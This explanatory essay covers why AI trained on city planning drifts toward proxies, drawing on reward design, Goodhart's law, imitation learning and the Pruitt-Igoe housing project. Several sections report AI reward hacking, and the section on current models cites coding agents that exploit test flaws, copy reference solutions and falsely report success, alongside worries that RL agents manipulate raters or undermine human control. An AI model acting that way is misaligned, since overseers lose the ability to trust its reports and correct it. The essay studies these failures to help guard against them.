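# Training AI on Hard-to-Evaluate Tasks: Why Rewards and Examples Fail for City Planning

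## Why city planning is hard to train for: the argument and its terms

In machine learning, people train a system to do a task instead of writing out the rules it should follow. The system attempts the task, a person or program measures how well it did, and a training procedure adjusts it to improve later attempts. This works best when performance is easy to measure, as when a program counts the points in a game or a person checks whether a photograph shows a dog. City plans are hard to evaluate because their effects take decades to arrive, some effects go unnoticed even then, and experts who know all the facts may still disagree about which of two plans is better.

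Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), three researchers at OpenAI, argued in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that tasks like city planning leave a learning system with nothing suitable to learn from. Their main example was a public transit system, and they also named economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. They did not write about whole cities, but a city plan contains a transit system, along with housing, drainage and schools, so it is at least as hard to train for.

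### Training signals

A training signal is any information about how well a learning system did that a training procedure can use to improve it. Most machine learning theory assumes the signal is available and studies how to learn from it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the paper, pointed out that in practice the signal has to come from somewhere. The two main kinds of machine learning need it in different forms.

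In supervised learning, the signal is a set of examples paired with the right answers, called labels. A system that reads handwritten digits, for instance, receives an image of a 7 and returns a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The training procedure uses the label to compute a loss, a number that is large when the system gave the correct digit a low probability. The loss is often the negative logarithm of that probability, so if the system gave "7" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The procedure then adjusts the system's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, slightly to lower the loss. After many images, the probability might be 0.9 and the loss about 0.1.

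The examples can also be actions, such as what a driver did at the wheel or what a planning office drew for a site. Supervised learning on such examples is called imitation. The loss measures only the distance from the example, so the system learns to reproduce the example, whatever its quality. The writer Brian Christian said in *#92*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, that supervised learning by default imitates whatever process produced the training data. If a company screens applicants with a system trained on its hires from the 1990s, it will hire more people like them.

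Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no right answer to copy. The system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions that earned more than usual more likely. Suppose a planning system draws two layouts for the same site, and they earn rewards of 6 and 4. The average is 5, so training makes layouts like the first more likely and layouts like the second less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the system moves towards high-scoring layouts, including some that no planner has drawn. This makes RL attractive but also dangerous, because a layout can score highly without being good.

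Both procedures work the same way whether the signal is right or wrong. A mislabelled 7 changes the parameters just as a correctly labelled one does.

Christian recounted two results from video games that show what happens when the signal is missing and when it is wrong. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind announced a single design of RL system that played most of a large set of Atari games better than people do. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder, cross a conveyor belt, jump a chasm and dodge an enemy before earning the first 100 points. A system that begins by acting at random never gets that far, so every attempt earned zero reward and training had no differences between attempts to use. DeepMind researchers later added a bonus for reaching screens the system had not seen before, which enabled it to play most of the game.

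The bonus was a proxy, a measure used in place of what one wants because it is easier to observe. New screens usually mean progress, but not always. Researchers from OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, put a television in a maze that a system rewarded for novelty was supposed to escape. The system stopped in front of the television because its changing pictures supplied more novelty than the maze did. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want.

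### Who or what can supply the signal

Christiano and colleagues laid out the possibilities in a table that crosses the two kinds of learning with three sources of the training signal.

| | A program can supply it | A person can supply it | Neither can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

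The tasks in the left-hand column have an exact test. The rules of Go determine who won, and a few lines of code can check that a list of numbers is in order. The tasks in the middle column have no such test, because no formula defines a dog or a considerate driver. But people recognise both, so they can label the photographs, drive the car themselves, or watch the system drive and score it.

The right-hand column holds tasks that the paper describes as "beyond human scale". One person can neither carry them out nor take in enough of what the AI system observes to judge its behaviour. The column has two entries, long-term prediction and designing a transit system, which differ in a way that matters for cities. A forecast of traffic in 2046 can eventually be checked against the actual traffic. With a transit system, people would still have to decide after thirty years how much a lower cost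 should count against worse service to the outskirts, and they could only guess how the rejected design would have done.

The paper's description of common practice is out of date. In 2018 most machine learning used human labels or a reward computed by a program, and RL from human judgements was only beginning. Since then RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) has become routine. Developers first train a reward model to predict how people would score an output, then use RL to train the main system towards high predicted scores. Christiano helped to invent the method. RLHF fills the middle of the bottom row but leaves the right-hand column unchanged, because predicting people's scores adds nothing to what those people know. In 2018 Christiano and his co-authors knew of no general method for that column. Their proposal, iterated amplification, would in effect move tasks out of it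 by having a person, helped by copies of the current model, produce the training signal for the next model.

### The argument in steps

Put in order and applied to a city, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system can learn a task only from a training signal.
2. Nobody can write a formula that scores city plans correctly.
3. Nobody can draw up a whole plan, or judge one, well enough to supply the signal in person.
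4. The results of a plan arrive too late to learn from.
5. So the standard methods train the system for something else. RL on a formula trains it to score well on a proxy, and supervised learning on existing plans trains it to do what planners have done.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition if it covers only training on the task itself. It leaves open whether a system could become good at planning by learning other tasks that are easier to check, and much of the current interest in hard-to-evaluate tasks is in that possibility.

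Step 2 is the claim that nobody has managed to write the formula down, though nobody has proved that it cannot exist. The argument for this claim is that a formula would have to cover a great deal. When Christiano and colleagues sketched a comparison of two transit designs, they listed usefulness to particular groups of riders, delays, effects on the landscape, disruption during construction and the right trade-off between present and future costs, and they did not treat the list as complete. Several of these require value judgements as well as facts.

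Step 3 is often worded too loosely. The paper claims only that there was no way to learn to do these tasks "much better than a human". OpenAI went further and said that people can neither perform such tasks nor judge them, yet people do plan transit systems and cities. On the paper's version, a city could train a system to produce plans as good as those of its own planning office, faster and for less money, but it could not train one to notice what the office overlooks. The argument is therefore about a limit on quality, and how much that limit matters depends on how good one thinks human planners are. The authors thought that human judgements of a transit design "may be very far from optimal".

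Step 4 rests mostly on arithmetic. Christiano and colleagues estimate that new data on the long-term health of a transit system takes ten years to arrive. Ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples to learn even the small puzzles in their experiments, and no country will build that many transit systems. A pretrained model needs far fewer examples than one trained from scratch, but each example would still arrive after the same delay.

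The conclusion in step 5 relies on Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it the target. In the paper's example, users' reported satisfaction may track the long-term benefit to society quite well as long as nobody is aiming at it. But a system trained with RL to maximize reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. The risk depends on how hard the measure is optimized. A city that uses a satisfaction survey to choose between three finished plans runs little risk, but a system that searches millions of plans for the highest score will find any that earn it for bad reasons.

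Christiano has since come to think this last step risks more than poor plans. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers now train AI agents with RL "to get as much reward as they can", and that this could motivate agents to pursue goals that merely correlate with reward, to the point of undermining human control. He considers recent incidents evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. In *Paul Christiano*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarized his view that repairing reward hacks and building better graders (whatever scores a system's output) will be useful for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

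### New abilities against safe imitation

The two failures in step 5 are opposite ends of one scale, and Christiano devised his scheme to escape the tradeoff between them. At the broad end, designers reward a system for the eventual consequences of its actions, such as how satisfied residents are with their district, and let it find whatever earns the most reward. Such a system may discover layouts no planner would have thought of. But nobody can specify a broad objective that covers everything people care about, so the system optimizes a proxy, and even a proxy that is almost right can have a disastrous optimum. At the narrow end, designers have the system copy an expert, or reward each small choice according to how reasonable the expert finds it. This keeps the system within the range of known human behaviour, which reduces the risk without eliminating it, but also reduces the chance of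 a plan better than the expert's.

The game of Go shows how much imitation can limit an AI's ability. DeepMind trained part of AlphaGo, its first champion program, to predict the moves of skilled human players from a database of about 50 million positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It learned by playing against itself, became far stronger, and found moves that human players had not thought of, as Christian told 80,000 Hours. This gain did not reduce safety, because winning was exactly what DeepMind wanted and a program could check who had won. A city has no equivalent of the final score, so a planner's choice between the two ends of the scale involves a tradeoff between ability and safety.

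Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from what they do, then pursues those goals more skilfully than they can. At Stanford, a system learned to fly a model helicopter through stunts by working out what a human pilot was attempting, and then flew them better than the pilot. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to tasks beyond human scale. Predicting what people would prefer if they had no cognitive limits would take an accurate model of human thinking, and no data could show which model was right because nobody ever observes those preferences. The helicopter system could learn from a botched loop because it still looked like an attempt at a loop. But if a planner never thought about flooding, nothing in the plan would show a wish to prevent it.

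### Four ways for a task to be hard to evaluate

The phrase "hard to evaluate" covers four properties that can occur separately.

Fuzzy tasks are tasks without clear criteria for success, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Writing short poems is an example. Competent readers will disagree about which of two poems is better, and no test will settle it. But each poem fits on a page, and a reader can see everything about it today that could be seen in twenty years. A designer who wants poems that readers like can still train on the average opinion of many readers.

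A task's size is separate from how hard it is to evaluate. A person checking that a list of 100 million names is in alphabetical order, at one name per second and without sleep, would need more than three years. But the criterion is very clear, and a program can do the job in moments.

Another difficulty is delayed downsides, which are harms that appear long after the choice. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know which of two varnishes will protect a park bench for longer. A bench is small, and anybody can see whether its varnish is peeling, but it has to stand outdoors for ten years first. The manufacturer can wait, or imitate ten years of weather in a laboratory.

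A subtle downside is a harm that is already present but likely to be missed by a competent reviewer. For example, a boiler that leaks carbon monoxide into a bedroom is doing harm now, in one small room, by a standard nobody disputes. The gas has no smell, so a careful visitor may not notice it, but a cheap detector will find it.

Any one of these properties would still leave a usable signal. City planning has all of them, and they undermine one another's remedies. A program can handle the size only if someone can give it a clear criterion. Polling people can make up for missing criteria, but the poll goes wrong if everyone overlooks the same harm. Detectors exist only for harms that someone has already thought of. Waiting for results helps little if people don't notice the harm when it comes or can't trace it to the plan.

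*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for part of this combination. These are tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper is about undetected errors in safety research carried out by AI agents. Systematic errors matter because adding reviewers does not average them out. Suppose reviewers score plans from 0 to 10, and each score is off by about 2 points at random. The average of 100 reviewers will be off by only about 0.2, because random errors largely cancel. But if all 100 also overlook the same flood risk and so score the plan 1.5 points too high, their average will be too high by about the same amount, and adding a thousand more reviewers who overlook it would not help. A task can be fuzzy without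 being hard to supervise in this sense, as the poems are for a designer who only wants to please readers.

### A district of 20,000 residents

Suppose a city wants a plan for a new riverside district of 20,000 residents, and four things matter: short journeys, enough homes, safety from floods, and contact between neighbours. At 2.3 people per home, the district needs about 8,700 homes. The city is considering two plans.

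| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 9,200 | 8,700 |
| Average daily journey | 14 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Riverside meadow | Built over | Left open to hold floodwater |
| Entrances to homes | Private, from a garage | Shared courtyards and stairs |

The city can measure the homes and the journeys right away, by counting the homes on the drawings and running a standard traffic calculation. Plan A does better on both measures.

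The delayed downside is flood risk. Suppose building over the meadow creates a 2% chance of a serious flood in any year, and leaving it open makes the chance negligible. Plan A then has about a 90% chance (0.98^5) of avoiding a serious flood in its first five years. The chance of at least one rises to about 33% over twenty years and about 64% over fifty. An inspector who visits after five years will most likely find a dry district with more homes and shorter journeys than plan B would have had.

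The loss of contact between neighbours is a subtle downside. It begins the week people move in, but residents who go from their car to their kitchen without meeting anyone seldom write to the council about it, and a competent reviewer checking the drawings will be looking at road widths and fire exits. A survey could detect the loss if someone thought to ask how many neighbours each resident knows by name.

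Even with all this information, plan B is not clearly better. Plan A's 500 extra homes would house another 1,150 people, and reasonable planners will disagree about how many extra homes would justify a one-in-three chance of a flood within twenty years. A real plan would also contain thousands of decisions, while the table has four rows. Only the top two rows hold numbers that a computer could use today, so a designer who needs a reward will naturally use those.

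## Training on a reward written by hand

The designer has to combine the number of homes and the average journey time into a single score to use them as a reward. Suppose every 100 homes add 1 point and every minute of the average daily journey subtracts 2 points. Plan A then scores 92 − 28 = 64 and plan B scores 87 − 32 = 55. Other weights would change the gap, but plan A would still score higher because it does better on both measures. RL then searches for the plan with the highest score.

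A hand-written reward has two advantages. A program can score a plan with it in a fraction of a second, so the system can learn from millions of plans without anyone looking at them. The council can also read the formula and argue about the weights, which it cannot do with a planner's intuition.

### A system that lays out neighbourhoods

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system to replan two communities in Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each about four square kilometres. The system kept the roads and most of the homes and decided where to put schools, hospitals, clinics, offices, shops, recreation and parks. It placed these one at a time, in a fixed order that began with hospitals. A plan can take 100 placements with 4,000 options for each, which is too many combinations to try them all, so the system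 uses one neural network to give each location a probability and another to predict the plan's final score. When a finished plan beats the prediction, training raises the probability of the placements in it. Training took about two days and more than a million plans.

The reward for land use was α × Service + Ecology, where α is a weight the designer chooses. To calculate Service, the program finds the fraction of five needs (education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment) that have a facility within 500 metres of each residential block, then averages over all blocks. A block with a school, a clinic and a shop in range, but no office or entertainment, scores 3/5. Ecology is the share of residential land within 300 metres of a park or open space. On an empty test grid, the system also drew roads, with a separate reward for their density, connections and spacing.

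Eight professional planners from Britain and China worked on the same two sites under the same requirements. The supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* gives each planner's scores.

| | System | Best planner on this measure | Average of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huilongguan, service | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Huilongguan, ecology | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
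| Dahongmen, service | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Dahongmen, ecology | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The system matched or beat every planner on both measures, but it had practised on those measures for a million plans, so the result mainly shows that RL is very good at raising a written score. The evidence that its plans were better overall is weaker. One hundred designers compared ten pairs of plans, each with one human plan and one AI plan, without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference in most pairs, though the AI plan won 76 and 85 of the 100 votes in two of them. Both plans in each pair also followed a concept that people had supplied, such as a recreation centre at a certain spot, so the test compared human plans with plans made by people and AI together.

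The formula is incomplete even in what it covers. It uses straight-line distance, so a school across a railway counts as near. A clinic counts the same however many patients it serves. Any leftover land becomes open space. When the researchers gave ecology more weight, the system learned to leave vacant land around the community, which raised the ecology score whether or not anyone would want to use it. In the riverside district, the meadow would earn points as green space close to homes but none for holding floodwater, so a lawn on higher ground would earn just as much.

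Zheng and colleagues acknowledged the larger omissions. They set aside hundreds of practical rules, and they wrote that real planning would also have to deal with land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification. They did fix one fault. A trained system had put schools right beside hospitals and clinics, which planners avoid for the pupils' sake. The researchers barred such placements and trained the system further, which removed the fault. Service stayed at 0.64, and ecology rose from 0.71 to 0.75. Because the faulty plan had scored almost as well, the researchers could not have found the fault from the score and had to know the rule.

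### Newer planners, similar rewards

Systems from 2026 have more capable planners but still rely on scores written by hand. *CityPlanner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to train a language model that reads the files for a planning task, drafts a plan, runs a program that evaluates it and revises the draft. *Intelli-Planner* (2026) has a language model suggest what to build on each site in communities in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. Its reward adds several measures with equal weights, and choosing equal weights is as much a value judgement as choosing any others.

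*Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on a hand-written reward to plan redevelopment around metro stations in Shanghai. The reward gives a weight of 0.5 to density near the station, 0.25 to predicted metro use, 0.2 to feasibility (less demolition and new construction) and 0.05 to a mix of land uses. At Xintiandi, a central station, the system's plan scored 1.04, compared with 0.18 for the existing layout and 0.58 for the best rival method.

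Office density accounted for about 80% of that 1.04. Predicted metro use, a main reason for building around a station, rose only 14%, from 0.199 to 0.227. The designers had given offices three times the weight of homes to encourage jobs near the station, and RL took this preference to an extreme, with a distance-weighted density score of 3.34 for offices and 0.01 for homes.

The researchers then asked 19 students, researchers and practitioners to set the weights. The panel cared less about density, and the density score of the resulting plan was 0.22 instead of 1.70. Some members still thought the plan looked generic and neglected the area's history, and others worried about heat and lack of shade around the office blocks. The reward had no term for any of these concerns. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it also had none for affordability, secure tenancy or the risk of displacing residents.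 They present the system as a source of options for planners, who make the final decision.

### Why optimization punishes omissions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why a quality left out of the reward tends to end up as low as it can go, rather than about average. In the paper's model, a person cares about several qualities, and the reward counts only some of them. All the qualities draw on the same limited resources, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. The first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every uncounted quality is at its floor.

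If an uncounted quality is still above its floor, optimization has not finished, because the optimizer can reduce that quality slightly, use what this frees to improve a counted one, and get a higher reward.

Suppose the city has 100 units of land and money to divide among four qualities of the riverside district: short journeys, enough homes, flood safety and contact between neighbours. Each quality must have at least 1 unit, and the city starts with 10 in each and 60 unspent. The true value of a plan is the sum of ln(x) over all four qualities, where x is the number of units a quality has. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 20 to 40. The reward is the sum of ln(x) over journeys and homes only.

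| | Journeys, homes, flood safety, contact | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| Budget spent | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 7.38 | 11.98 |
| Uncounted qualities halved | 45, 45, 5, 5 | 7.61 | 10.83 |
| Uncounted qualities at the floor | 49, 49, 1, 1 | 7.78 | 7.78 |

While there is unspent money, the reward and the true value both rise by 2.77, so the reward would appear to be an excellent measure at this stage. Once the money is gone, the only way to raise the reward is to take money from flood safety and contact. The last step of training adds 0.41 to the reward and removes 4.20 from the true value, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The best plan would put 25 units into each quality, for a true value of 12.88, but the optimizer doesn't choose it because its reward is only 6.44.

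The final true value depends on the floor. If regulations kept flood safety and contact at 5 or above, training would stop at a true value of 10.83, which is still better than the start. With a floor of about 2.1, the true value would end where it started. With no floor, it could fall indefinitely, because ln(x) has no lower limit. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows more generally that optimizing an incomplete reward eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an uncounted quality can fall far enough and that extreme trade-offs between qualities stop being worthwhile. Building codes and flood standards therefore greatly limit the damage from a bad reward.

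The model also assumes that all the qualities compete, but in a real city some of them improve together. Shops within walking distance might bring neighbours into contact, so contact would improve even if the reward had no term for it. But the meadow competes directly with homes, because building on it is an easy way to raise the score.

### The cars that never merged

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when stronger systems optimize a slightly wrong reward. In one simulation, cars join a motorway from a ramp. RL controls some of the cars, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. The researchers wanted short average journey times but rewarded high average speed, which sounds like the same thing.

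Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little, while larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp. In an invented example, 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 and the average speed is 28.6, so the reward is higher. Over three kilometres, merging gives everyone a journey of 120 seconds. Stopping cuts that to 100 seconds for 20 drivers, but if the last driver takes an hour, the average journey is 267 seconds.

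The study covered nine flawed rewards in four settings: traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of them led to worse results by the true measure. In four of those five, behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted the change. The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, though not in the merging example. A city that checks whether its score tracks residents' welfare in existing districts would therefore learn little about what happens when an AI optimizes that score heavily.

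The other four flawed rewards did not cause this harm. In the Atari game, for example, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and earned more points in the game, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane safely at the start.

### How often current models hack their rewards

The best current figures come from programming, where automatic tests usually determine the score. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 successful attempts by AI models. They counted a violation only if the record showed that the model had knowingly exploited a flaw that affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, they found violations in the following shares of the tasks each model passed.

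| Developer | Earlier model | Middle model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

In many of the violations, the model looked up the reference solution in the project's saved history. The models did not all run under the same conditions, so the comparison is rough. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had a rate of 67%, so a different mix of tasks explains little of the drop.

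Other evaluations give the model a task that it cannot complete honestly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one, ImpossibleBench, whose designers change a coding task's tests so that no correct program can pass and count any pass as a hack. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites developers' 2026 figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and 57.1% of its judges' decisions found reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

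These percentages measure different behaviours, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them into one rate. It also cites a comparison that suggests RL is a cause. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version of the same model after RL, did so in 13.9%.

The recent falls show that models can exploit known flaws much less often, but city planning has a different problem. Auditors can recognize a stolen solution because the task has an intended solution that the model bypassed. A planning system that builds over the meadow has done exactly what it was rewarded for, without breaking a rule or hiding anything, so an audit for cheating would find nothing wrong.

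### Repairing the reward

A designer who knows all this has several options. In the worked example, each of them helps.

| Remedy | Where training ends | True value | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49, 49, 1, 1 | 7.78 | |
| Add a term for flood safety | 33, 33, 33, 1 | 10.49 | That floods matter, how to measure the risk, and its weight |
| Keep uncounted qualities at 10 or above | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 11.98 | What the uncounted qualities are, and when a plan lowers them |
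| Stop when the budget is spent | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 11.98 | When true value peaks |
| Keep revising the reward | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 12.88 | What a little more of each quality is worth at every stage |

Adding terms to the reward is the obvious remedy, but it only helps with what the designer thinks of. If only flood safety gets a term, contact between neighbours still falls to its lowest possible level. The new term also has to measure the right thing. When Yang and colleagues raised the weight on feasibility from 0.2 to 0.8, the feasibility score rose from 0.45 to 0.58, and they describe the new plan as keeping more of the existing buildings. But by their figures, the share of existing floor space that the plan demolishes also rose, from 34% to 47%. If those figures are right, the system made up for the extra demolition by building very little, since density near the station fell to a third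 of its existing level.

Constraints are easier to write than new reward terms because a limit needs no weight. A designer can forbid the demolition of a historic house without deciding how many homes it is worth. When Yang and colleagues forbade demolition on parcels with shikumen, the traditional lane houses of Shanghai, the score at Xintiandi fell by a third, from 1.04 to 0.69. A ban on building over the meadow in the riverside district would be equally simple, but a line on a map cannot protect contact between neighbours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that gains in reward are real gains if every uncounted quality stays constant, but noted that such constancy is hard to guarantee when the list of qualities is long and partly unknown. Optimizers also tend to choose plans right at the limit, so the limit itself has to be safe.

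Stopping early relies on the first gains in reward usually being real improvements. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several studies of limited optimization, including Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for "quantilizers", which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the very best. For example, a city could collect plans of the kind that its own office draws and pick one at random from the top-scoring tenth. If 1 in 1,000 of the office's plans would be disastrous, the chance of picking a disaster is at most 1 in 100. But the city gives up most of the search for unusual plans, which was the reason to use RL. It also has to trust that the office's own plans are rarely disastrous, which nobody can check quickly when the disaster is a flood decades away. Without such a guarantee, the designer needs some other way to tell when to stop, and the reward can't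 be used for this because it is still rising.

The last remedy is to revise the reward repeatedly during training. At (40, 40, 10, 10), one more unit is worth about 1/40 if the city spends it on journeys and 1/10 if it spends it on flood safety. A designer who sees this can rewrite the reward to favour flood safety, train a little more and check again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that repeated revisions lead to the best plan if the optimizer holds the other qualities fixed during each round and doesn't change things faster than people can notice and respond. For a plan on paper, people would have to notice the flood risk in the drawings, because a single round could take twenty years if they waited for a flood.

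All of these remedies need information about the qualities the designer left out, or about plans already known to be safe. They help a city that knows its problems and has trouble balancing them, but they do little about a subtle downside that nobody has noticed. Designers can also replace the formula with a model of people's judgements, so that the information comes from those judgements instead.

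### Where a written reward works

Traffic signals are a good use for a written reward because people want little from them besides short waits. Sensors can measure the waits within minutes, and engineers can restore the old timing the same day if a new one turns out badly. *AI Agent as Urban Planner* (2023) describes an RL system that used live sensor data to set the length of traffic lights and cut average waits significantly, both in rush hour and in ordinary traffic. The reward still has to include nearly everything that matters. If the sensors detect only cars, the system can shorten drivers' waits by making pedestrians wait longer. Engineers know to set a minimum crossing time, which prevents the worst of this.

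Parts of a city plan come close to this standard. Suppose the council has already settled the roads and homes of the riverside district and protected the meadow. It now wants to place four clinics so that as many residents as possible live within 500 metres of one. A program can measure nearly everything that matters about this choice, and RL may well find a better arrangement than a planner would. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend that people supply the concept and adjust the result while the system fills in the layout. Their system fills in a layout in under a second, compared with 50 to 100 minutes for a designer.

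### How the failure shows

The warning sign is a score that keeps rising after independent audits have stopped improving. To detect it, the city has to choose some measures, keep them out of the reward and apply them to the best plan at regular points in training. For the district, a hydrologist could model a severe flood, and a sociologist could estimate from the drawings how often residents would meet. In the worked example, both would report 10 when the budget runs out, then 5, then 1, while the reward rose from 7.38 to 7.61 to 7.78.

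Automatic alarms are a weaker substitute. Pan and colleagues built several that compare a system's actions with those of a smaller system that people had already checked. Each alarm did little better than chance, or worse than chance, on at least one of five tasks. They also warned that if designers put an alarm into the training objective, the system will learn to get past it. If the city added the hydrologist's model to the reward, the system would learn to get past that too, and the city would need another flood audit.

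The audits also have to cover outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as flooding and whether neighbours know one another. An auditor who only recounted the homes and retimed the journeys would confirm every gain, even for the plan that did worst on those outcomes.

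## Training on examples of good plans

A city can show the system plans that people admire instead of writing a formula. Planners may draw courtyards where neighbours can meet, even if they never list contact between neighbours as a goal, and a system that copies their drawings will copy the courtyards too. Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that for many tasks, demonstrating good behaviour is simple but designing a reward is hard.

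Suppose the developers collect 200 admired districts and record each as 50 successive decisions, such as the route of the main road or the location of the school. Each training example consists of the site, the plan so far and what the planner did next. Training raises the probability the system assigns to the planner's choice, as it did with the handwritten digits. This method, called behaviour cloning, is the simplest form of imitation. To plan a new district, the trained system makes one decision, adds it to the plan and moves on to the next.

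### Praise that did not last

The people who choose the examples cannot screen out a downside they don't see. Pruitt-Igoe, a public housing project in St. Louis, Missouri, had 33 identical eleven-storey buildings. The lifts stopped only at every third floor and opened onto glazed galleries, which the architects hoped would create a neighbourhood within each building. *The Pruitt-Igoe Myth* (Bristol, 1991) traces how opinion of the project changed.

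| Year | Event | Would a collector of admired plans include it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | *Architectural Forum* praises the design | Yes |
| 1954 | The project opens, and the first tenants seem pleased | Yes |
| 1956 | *Architectural Record* praises the lifts and galleries | Yes |
| 1957 | Occupancy peaks at 91% | Yes |
| 1960 | The local press reports that some design features make the project's problems worse | Perhaps |
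| 1965 | *Architectural Forum* retracts nearly all its praise | No |
| 1972 | Demolition begins | No |

The retraction came 14 years after the praise. By then tenants called the galleries "gauntlets" because gangs attacked people walking through them to their doors.

Even the published record of which plans won praise contains errors. Later books describe Pruitt-Igoe as an award-winning design, but Bristol found that it never won an architectural prize. Cochran Gardens, an earlier St. Louis project by the same architects, had won two. A program that searched the literature for award-winning plans would collect Pruitt-Igoe along with Cochran Gardens.

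Opinion of Brasília has split rather than reversed since Brazil inaugurated it as the new capital in 1960, when people called it the Capital of Hope. Critics later complained that the centre is hard to cross on foot and has few ordinary streets where people meet. UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 1987, as a creative masterpiece and an outstanding example of its type of architecture. Both views can be right, because neither UNESCO criterion covers whether a resident can walk to a shop. A collection of "admired" plans therefore mixes plans that people admire for very different reasons.

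A collector who waits some years and throws out the plans that turned out badly can still keep most of the flawed ones. Suppose 60 admired riverside districts are ten years old, and 45 stand on flood meadows. If each of the 45 has a 2% chance of a serious flood in any year, about 8 will have flooded by now. Removing those leaves 52 plans, of which 37, or 71%, are for districts on flood meadows, compared with 75% before, so the system will still learn that good planners usually build there.

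### What a drawing leaves out

It is also hard to say what a failed plan got wrong. In *Defensible Space* (1972), Oscar Newman blamed Pruitt-Igoe's crime and vandalism on its layout, including long corridors that residents could not see from their flats. Bristol argues that design was probably the least important of several causes. The law required the housing authority to pay for maintenance out of rents, so when tenants left, repairs stopped and more tenants left. The remaining tenants were increasingly poor. The federal government had also insisted on building so cheaply that doorknobs and locks broke on first use.

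Heathcott, in *Public Housing Stands Alone*, adds that St. Louis lost 27% of its population between 1950 and 1970. His comparisons with other towers are the best evidence against blaming the buildings' height. The twelve-storey buildings at Cochran Gardens stayed much fuller than eight-storey ones at another St. Louis project, and many middle-class families in New York live in towers that look much like public housing. But Heathcott also concedes that Newman had some reason to say that the lifts and galleries made crime worse. The design probably had faults that would have mattered much less in a growing city with money for repairs.

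A drawing doesn't show the repair budget or the city's future population. A system that learned to avoid plans like Pruitt-Igoe might avoid all towers, although towers worked elsewhere, and one that learned from Cochran Gardens might copy its towers, although they may have had little to do with its success.

A related problem can arise even if every example is good. The system has to work out which features of a situation led the planner to a decision, and it may pick the wrong ones. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives as its main example a system that learns to drive from video of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it doesn't brake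 for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. A system that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

Checking the system's predictions on examples kept out of training does not reveal the problem. The same paper cites tests in a realistic driving game that compared a system given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The system given the path predicted the demonstrations better, but drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

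Something similar could happen with city plans. Suppose planners choose a site for a school and then add a bus stop outside it. If developers hide one item in a finished plan and train a system to predict where it belongs, the system may learn to put schools next to bus stops. On an empty site, the system has no bus stops to go by, and on a site that already has some, it may put the school beside a busy road.

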